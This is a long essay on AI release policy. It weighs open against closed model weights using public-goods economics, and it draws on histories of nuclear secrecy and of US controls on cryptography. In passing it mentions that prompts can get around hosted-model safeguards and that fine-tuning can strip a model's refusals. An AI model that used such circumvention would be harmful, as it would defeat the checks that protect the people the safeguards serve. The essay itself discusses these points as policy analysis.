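# When dual-use AI capability should be a public good and when it should be controlled

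## Public goods, controlled goods and the status of model weights

Dual-use knowledge and technology can be used for both good and serious harm. A method for finding software flaws helps engineers fix them and helps thieves break in. Research on how a virus spreads helps vaccine makers and might help someone planning an outbreak. Scientists, companies and governments have argued for most of a century over which knowledge of this kind to share, and they now also argue over whether to share the weights of trained AI models. The weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own machines, which makes the model closed, or post it for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight.

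### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is both, which makes it a private good. A film in a half-empty cinema is excludable, because the owner sells tickets, but non-rival, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. Economists call that a club good. A street light is neither rival nor excludable: it shines on whoever walks past, and it is a public good. (Fish in the open sea fill the remaining slot, rival but hard to fence off.)

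The economist Paul Samuelson introduced non-rivalry in 1954, when he defined a collective good as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Richard Musgrave added excludability five years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, and the usual definition now requires a public good to be both non-rival and non-excludable. But CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* treats non-rivalry as the main property and counts a film shown in a cinema as an "excludable public good". The stricter definition is more useful for AI because the dispute is almost entirely about exclusion.

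Samuelson meant his definition as an extreme case. Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that the 1954 paper contained no examples. A year later, Samuelson offered bread, an outdoor circus and national defence as examples, probably in reply to the critic Stephen Enke, who had pointed out that highways, hospitals and libraries get worse as more people use them. Samuelson conceded that most real cases are blends.

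Goods can also move between categories, because how excludable a good is depends on locks, laws and effort as well as on the good itself. Radio was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. Land is private more because courts back the owner than because of fences, which anyone can climb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even cars would cease to be excludable if locks became expensive enough or the police stopped pursuing thieves.

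### The case for sharing knowledge

Knowledge is the standard example of a non-rival good, which one person can use without leaving less for others. *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, uses the example of a mathematical theorem. A teacher who explains the theorem to a student still has it, and once someone has published it, nobody can keep others from using it. Stiglitz argues that because an additional user adds no cost, excluding people is wasteful even where it is possible. Learning the theorem may still take years of study, but he compares this to the effort of fetching water from a lake, which is public all the same.

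A public good is hard to fund. Suppose two people each value a radio station at 100 and the station costs 150 to build. It is worth building, because together they value it at 200, and if they split the cost each comes out 25 ahead. But if one of them pays alone, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station isn't built. According to Stiglitz, governments mainly deal with this problem by funding research directly or by granting patents and copyrights, which make knowledge excludable for a while so that inventors can charge for it. Patent holders must disclose their inventions in return, so some firms prefer trade secrets. A metals company can hide how it makes an alloy, although a competitor can still analyse what is in it. Stiglitz accepts that much knowledge is therefore an "impure" public good.

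Sociologists have a separate argument for sharing that doesn't depend on efficiency. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described the rules that scientists hold one another to. He called one of them "communism", meaning that scientific findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Secrecy is "the antithesis of this norm". Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Later writers admired his talent but found him somewhat selfish. In a footnote added after the war, Merton remarked that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work.

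### Describing a good and deciding to share it

"Public good" is a descriptive term in economics, so calling something a public good does not settle whether anyone should share it. CORE Econ could charge for its textbook but chooses not to. A government can spend heavily to keep non-rival knowledge secret.

Stiglitz argues that nobody should be excluded from knowledge because another user costs nothing. This works for theorems because one more person knowing a theorem rarely hurts anyone. A recipe for a nerve agent is just as non-rival, but any harm from sharing it falls on people who never read it. Rivalry measures only what users take from each other, so it leaves out the harm they might do to everyone else.

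Economists use the term "public bad" for a harm that spreads in the same way as a public good. Air pollution is one, because one person's suffering from it does not reduce anyone else's. CORE Econ's other example is polio, which became "excludable" once a vaccine let people protect themselves. Protection, in turn, is a public good, because an army or police force that makes a district safe does so for everyone in it, including those who paid nothing. Stiglitz includes both knowledge and international security in his list of five global public goods. Publishing a dual-use capability can therefore add to knowledge while reducing security, and the definitions do not establish which effect is larger.

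The holder of a club good may exclude people for any reason, most often money. A good is controlled when the law, a licence or the holder's own access rules restrict its transfer or use because of the harm it could do. A monthly subscription makes an AI service a club good, while an identity check before the service answers detailed questions about pathogens makes that part of it a controlled good. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, and a company that has spent that much has a commercial reason to keep the weights whatever it believes about their danger. Openness can also be profitable, so a company may choose either course without considering safety. In the economic model in *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and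 Zhang, 2025), a firm tightens access until the extra profit no longer makes up for the users, outside improvements and reputation it gives up.

### What weights are

An AI model's weights are the numbers it uses in the long series of calculations that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs a very large number of examples through the model, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs improve.

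Carrying out a method described in a scientific paper takes skill, equipment and usually a good deal of trial and error. Someone who has a model's weights can have the model do some of that work, such as writing a working piece of code, without understanding how it arrived at the result.

Source code, the text that programmers write, is a closer comparison, but a programmer can read source code and rebuild the program from it. Weights can't be read in that way, and a person who has only the weights can use and alter the model but cannot reproduce it without the training data and training code. This is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to calling most downloadable models "open-source AI". *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that lawyers and standards bodies have not agreed on how open-source principles apply to weights, and many developers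 write their own licences.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. It can be used to adapt a model to a neglected language or to remove its refusals to help with crimes.

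To run a model, a person needs the weights, software to load them, and a powerful enough computer, either owned or rented in a data centre. How powerful the computer must be depends largely on the model's size, which varies widely. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk but is far more than a laptop can hold in memory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of malicious use from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, who have the hardware and expertise. That seems right for now, though cloud rental and model compression both make it easier for actors with fewer resources to run these models.

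Publishing model weights makes them a public good, but the computing power needed to use them remains private. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) likewise distinguishes between weights, which are non-rival once released, and computing power, which is rival and easy to deny. A laboratory that can't afford the hardware therefore gets limited use from free weights.

### One file in four states

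Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. At first, the weights sit on the company's servers, where only some of the staff can reach them. In economic terms, they are a club good with one member. Whether they stay secret depends on the company's security. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, but data centres may not be able to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

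Next the company offers the model as a hosted service. Customers send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can monitor use, limit how much anyone gets, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these as the powers that a host has over a model but loses over every downloaded copy. They give the company real but incomplete control. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards, and a competitor can copy some of the model's capability without the weights by training its own model to imitate the answers.

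The company may also share the model with selected partners, such as the security teams of large software firms. It keeps control over how they use the model if they access it through the hosted service. But if it gives them copies of the weights, excluding others depends on the security of every recipient, especially the least secure.

Once the company publishes the weights, access is no longer limited to a list of members. The file then meets both parts of the definition of a public good, because nobody can be excluded from using it and one person's use does not leave less for others.

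### Why publication is final

The company can more or less reverse the earlier steps by closing the service, dropping a partner, or demanding that partners delete their copies and hoping that they do. It cannot reverse publication, because anyone who downloads the model has a complete copy and can make more without the company's help or knowledge. When the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B, it used BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Websites that host models can delete them, which probably stops many casual users but does little to stop people who already have the file or know someone who does.

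Weaknesses are also harder to fix once a model's weights are published. A company that hosts a model can fix a weakness for all of its users. If it has published the weights, it can only release a corrected version and hope people switch, and those who want to exploit the weakness have good reason to keep the old one. Licences are a weak substitute for this control. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military use.

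NTIA points out, however, that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect than on a private computer. So although published weights cannot be recalled, their large-scale use can still be restricted to some extent.

A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues treat as a defining feature of the subject. This is a good reason to be careful about publishing, but not a sufficient reason to refuse, because waiting also causes losses, some of them permanent. Researchers and defenders who go without the model for a year cannot recover that time. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that restriction delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, and that controlled access can also cause lasting losses, for example if attackers compromise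 the provider or a government captures it.

### The range of release options

There are more options between secrecy and full publication than the words "open" and "closed" suggest. The International AI Safety Report 2026 orders them by how much outsiders receive. In this list, an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

| Release option | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
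|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing to withdraw |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API access | Connect the model to their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model on the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
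| Weights, data and code | Also study and reuse how the developer made it, sometimes under licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |

Developers can combine these options or apply them to different people at different times, as in a staged release, which widens access group by group. They can also open the parts of a model separately. *AI openness*, an OECD summary for policymakers, distinguishes code, documentation, data and weights. For dual-use risk, the most important line is between the fourth and fifth rows, and many developers have crossed it. By the OECD's count, more than half of the foundation models on the commercial market in 2025 were open-weight.

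Zhang and Zhang tried to measure how public different models are, using an index that gives equal weight to non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to outsiders. By their figures, OpenAI's models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The decline is believable, since OpenAI published GPT-2's weights but not GPT-4's. The exact scores are less reliable. Alibaba's downloadable Qwen gets only 0.30 for non-rivalry, although one person downloading it leaves no less for anyone else. The index also counts social benefit as part of being public, which confuses whether a good is public with whether it should be shared. A model that did more harm would score as less public even if everyone could download it.

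Several model files can also provide the same capability. If three rival companies have already published models that find software flaws equally well, keeping a fourth one secret changes little. Much of the policy debate therefore concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. What should move a capability from one state to another, and who should decide? Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that the decision was made by whichever developer had the file, so one company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another freely published a comparable one after minimal testing.

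## Nuclear physics: voluntary silence, then secrecy by law

Physicists faced a version of this problem in 1939, when any laboratory could publish findings that others wanted to withhold. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

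Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists correctly thought that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

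### An appeal that needed everyone

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in Paris. The letter, now in the UC San Diego Library, is tentative. Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He added that American physicists were discussing whether to hold back papers, and promised to cable if they decided anything. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed the idea had lapsed, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

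Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had answered Szilard's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant acting as if the possibility were real. Fermi gave way in March, after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia group's papers.

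On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists backed the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

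Joliot's group refused in the first week of April. Joliot believed in openness among scientists, and the group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. They also wanted to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise the money. An American news release had also given them the impression that a group in Washington had already announced the key result. In fact, the Washington group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain this, but the French still decided to publish. Later that month Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able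 to work on the question.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote separately to their education ministry and war office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Almost every other important laboratory had been ready to delay publication, but Columbia now released its papers too.

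### The Breit committee

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy. He asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise it, and proposed extra pay for young physicists who would lose publications as a result. In April 1940 an admiral at a committee meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves, since the government would do nothing. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a promising reactor material. When Szilard suggested keeping this secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium.

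On 15 June 1940, *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. The two had not noticed the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By this time Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications, and he chaired its subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated each paper by mail, released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Authors would keep their original submission dates. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, though no law required it and no official took part.

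The fall of France explains much of the difference from 1939. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. The scheme was also easier to run, because Breit needed the agreement of a few American editors rather than every laboratory in four countries, and one editor's office handled nearly all important American physics papers. It also seems to have protected scientists' credit for their work. According to APS News (2024), the journal received the papers reporting plutonium in January and March 1941 and printed them only after the war, and two of the scientists involved, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

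Silence had drawbacks, and outsiders could notice it. *Time* reported that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because secrecy left so little new research to publish. In the Soviet Union, the young physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped appearing in the journals. He correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

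The scientists lost control of the system they had started. In his history *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein writes that self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication" (quoted in World BEYOND War's *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State*). The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and let people know only what their own tasks required. Scientists later complained about this rule, but Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces it to civilian science administrators who wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret. Despite these controls, Klaus Fuchs, one of the project's physicists, passed information to Moscow.

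### Did the silence mislead Germany?

Fermi's withheld graphite result is usually considered the great success of self-censorship. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite in January 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water, which was far scarcer, and never had enough. If Fermi's figure had been published, the Germans might have noticed that something was wrong with Bothe's. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist takes a similar view.

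Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, disagree. They recalculated the results in the wartime reports with modern data. Absorption is measured in millibarns, and a lower number means fewer neutrons are lost. Bothe's figure for carbon was 7.5 and Fermi's withheld figure was 3.0, compared with a modern value of about 3.15. But Fermi probably got close by luck, through errors in the experiment, and when Americans repeated the measurement in 1942 they got 4.9. Werner Heisenberg had also predicted 3.0 in a 1939 report to the German army, so the Germans already had the number Fermi withheld, at least as a prediction.

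Germany lacked pure graphite. Within months of Bothe's experiment, his colleague Wilhelm Hanle found traces of boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the same type of graphite. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the impurity and concluded that producing purer graphite was practically impossible. American graphite had been barely good enough until physicists found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and obtained the highest wartime priority for processing it. German industry had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

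Park and colleagues make a good case that materials and war priorities did more than one bad measurement to keep Germany from building a graphite reactor. The silence probably still deprived Germany of a useful clue, though the shortage of coke mattered more. A measurement is more convincing than a prediction, and if Fermi's had been published in the spring of 1940, Bothe would have had a reason to blame impurities for his result, and others a reason to look for cleaner carbon while the army was still interested. Withholding Turner's paper may have achieved even less, because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a closely related idea to the German army in July 1940.

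### Restricted Data

After the war, Congress had to decide how to handle the Manhattan Project's secrets. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist reports that legislators found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke during the debate, and they dropped the distinction.

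The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nearly all information about nuclear energy into a new category called Restricted Data. It covered information on making and using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a chain reaction), and using that material to generate power.

American secrets normally become secret when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it. It also doesn't have to come from the government. In principle, a physicist with no clearance or public funding who works out something about bomb design at home is forbidden to tell anyone. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the power to restrict privately generated information constitutionally questionable and notes that the government last used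 it in 2001.

Congress replaced the act in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors under licence and the government could cooperate with other countries, but it kept the category of Restricted Data. Section 141 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*, bars most exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations until effective international safeguards exist, but also states that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged". Restricted Data is secret by default, but the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to review it periodically and declassify what they can publish "without undue risk".

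### What the government released

The United States began releasing information about the bomb before it had a law restricting such information. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics and described the main ways of producing fissionable material, but not how to design the weapon. It also recounted Joliot's refusal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report partly to show scientists what they could discuss and make clear that everything else was still secret.

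The security rules for the Smyth Report included an early test for what AI policy now calls marginal risk. Smyth could include a fact if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, or if about fifteen of them could rediscover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. But Groves and his advisers were judging their own secrets, and critics at the time thought they had disclosed too much. The Soviet Union soon had a Russian translation of the report.

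President Eisenhower went much further in December 1953, when he proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share materials and knowledge for peaceful uses under an international agency. In August 1955 scientists from more than seventy countries met in Geneva and presented about a thousand papers, many on previously secret reactor work. The Soviet Union took part, and physicists who had worked in isolation for a decade could compare their measurements.

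Doctors, power companies and researchers all gained from the programme, but it also helped India develop a nuclear device. India trained many of its nuclear scientists through the programme, and in May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. India might well have built a device anyway, though probably later.

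### Three physicists and a library

With so much in print, the remaining secrets might not have been doing much. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, one of the two American weapons design laboratories, tested this from 1964 to 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has pieced together what happened in the Nth Country Experiment. (The name came from analysts who wondered which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb.)

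The laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible weapon design from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took three calendar years and about three person-years of effort. After the final briefing, James Frank, a veteran designer, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

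Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory chose its recruits strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. Designing the bomb took three person-years, but building one would also have required fissionable material. The experiment's own estimate was that the plants for making this material would cost $60 million, need several hundred staff and cost about $10 million a year to run.

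The three men held security clearances, and their work was Restricted Data even though it drew on published books. The Department of Energy still withholds most of the report, including the list of public sources. Withholding the list makes some sense because it would save a reader much of the three years the men spent.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the facts in an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had written it from what he said were unclassified sources. Officials replied that parts of the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and the government went to court.

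In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against an article about the hydrogen bomb. It was a prior restraint, a government order that stops publication before it happens, and he knew of no earlier American case like it. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found that it contained concepts missing from the public record and could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He granted the injunction because wrongly allowing the article might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly stopping it would damage press freedom in a way that a later court could repair.

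Other people then published what the court had forbidden. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources for the supposed secret, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described the secret in a letter to another senator, which the *Madison Press Connection* printed in full on a Sunday in September. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. By then *The Progressive* had spent $150,000 on lawyers. It published its article in November.

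No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so its legal force is unclear. His argument that one mistake would be worse than the other is reasonable, but it depends on the injunction preserving secrecy, and an injunction against one magazine could not bind everyone else who could assemble the same facts. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government gave the secret away by trying to suppress it. The attempt probably did at least confirm that Morland had got something right. Warren feared that publication would speed the spread of the hydrogen bomb. Five countries had it in 1979, and India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one, but not until 1998 and 2016. That slow pace suggests that something other than a lack of the article's information was holding countries back.

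### From ideas to material

The same 1946 act that created Restricted Data also made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country. The new Atomic Energy Commission could distribute it to laboratories and hospitals, but only in amounts too small for a bomb, and it had to take the material back from anyone who misused it. So the United States controlled both information and material from the beginning. As the information spread, control came to depend more on restricting the material.

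Material suits control much better. A kilogram of plutonium is a rival good, so if one country has it, another does not. Making it takes large plants that are expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors can weigh it and put a seal on the container. Sharing the physics of a reactor, by contrast, leaves nothing to inspect. (Some writers now hope that computing power could play the same part for AI.)

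The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower had proposed, opened in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and let the agency check all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they count and measure, and use cameras and seals between visits. To decide how much missing material should raise an alarm, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

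Some arms-control specialists have long argued that these figures are too high. Measurement error is another problem. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors also used to look mainly at what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly next to buildings they visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

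The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got round the controls in another way. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. His job gave him access to classified centrifuge designs, and he took copies back to Pakistan, along with the names of suppliers. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on these designs. From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and trading companies in several countries. The network mostly sold the means of making fissionable material rather than the material itself, so there was little for the IAEA to count. Many of the parts also had ordinary industrial uses, and export officials who saw one shipment at a time could easily miss what they were for.

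Western intelligence services had watched Khan for years before they arranged for a shipment of centrifuge parts to Libya to be stopped in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme that December and handed over weapon design documents that had also come from Khan's network. It had bought drawings and many parts but still had no working enrichment plant, while Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers, built theirs.

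## Cryptography: from state monopoly to open standards

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Any ordinary computer can do the mathematics, so governments have no scarce material to control, as they do with plutonium for nuclear weapons. From the late 1970s until 2000 the US government still tried to control ciphers as if they were weapons, using secrecy orders, export licences and pressure on researchers. It had rarely needed to before, because almost everyone who knew the subject well worked for a government. In the United States most of them worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects American ones. Those two jobs conflict whenever the agency finds a weakness in a cipher that both sides use.

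### Why cryptographers publish their ciphers

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army that loses a key can choose a new one in minutes, but if it relies on a secret method, one captured machine may force it to replace all the others.

Publication also produces evidence that a cipher works. Nobody has proved that any of the ciphers in everyday use is secure, so people trust them because skilled people have tried to break them and failed. The designer's own failure to break a cipher is weak evidence, since anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves. The evidence is stronger when many other people have tried for a long time and would have reported a success, which an intelligence agency might not do.

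The first cipher that the US government published for general use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), only partly met this test. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, and the National Bureau of Standards published it in 1975 and adopted it in 1977. Anyone could study the cipher, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for its design secret, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University objected that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, confirmed this with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours.

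The bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose the replacement through an open contest. Fifteen teams entered designs and spent the next few years trying to break one another's. The winning design, by two Belgian cryptographers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for classified information.

Designers of secret ciphers have often done worse. TETRA, a radio system used by police forces in many countries, relied on secret ciphers for over twenty years. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue disclosed that one of them, advertised with an 80-bit key, was only as strong as a cipher with a 32-bit key. Outside reviewers would probably have found this weakness quickly.

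Open review can be slow, though. SIKE, a cipher NIST was considering for its newest standards, was based on an idea researchers had studied for about a decade. In 2022 two academics in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Few people relied on it, so the failure did little damage.

### Warnings to researchers

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published an alternative, public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key and keeps a related one private, which lets strangers communicate securely. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system. Online banking and shopping later came to depend on these methods.

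In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, which was about to hold conferences on cryptography. He warned that papers on the subject might break the arms export rules, which covered cipher machines and technical data about ciphers. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative, and a Senate inquiry agreed. Stanford's lawyers told Hellman that the university could defend him but perhaps not his students, so at a conference at Cornell that October he presented two students' papers himself while the students stood beside him.

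The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also allows the Patent Office to forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, even a privately funded one. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. He faced up to two years in prison if he discussed his own work. The university protested, newspapers publicized the case, and the government withdrew the order in June. The Justice Department's lawyers had concluded in May that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas.

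Admiral Bobby Inman, who then ran the NSA, tried persuasion next. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not order them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, but the arrangement never became a general rule and faded during the 1980s.

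This arrangement was similar in design to Gregory Breit's 1940 scheme for fission papers, which had worked. But Breit had needed cooperation from only a few American editors, whereas cryptographers in 1981 published in mathematics, engineering and computing journals in several countries. The cryptographers also had reason to distrust the reviewer, a code-breaking agency that benefited when other people's ciphers stayed weak.

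### How long the secrets lasted

Governments kept several cryptographic discoveries secret, and later disclosures show how long each lead lasted. At GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, James Ellis had conceived public-key encryption by 1970, and two colleagues had worked out practical versions by 1974. GCHQ revealed this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The other case explains the secrecy about DES. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for attacking ciphers, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the technique in 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. IBM kept quiet after the NSA argued that disclosure would make the United States lose its advantage over other countries.

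| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The RSA method | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Public-key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 (the NSA knew too) | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

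GCHQ seems to have gained very little from discovering public-key cryptography first. It found no practical use for the methods at the time, and the Americans got the patents and the credit. Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years was more useful, because the NSA could presumably use the technique against foreign ciphers whose designers had never heard of it. The secrecy also did some harm to civilians. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis soon broke it.

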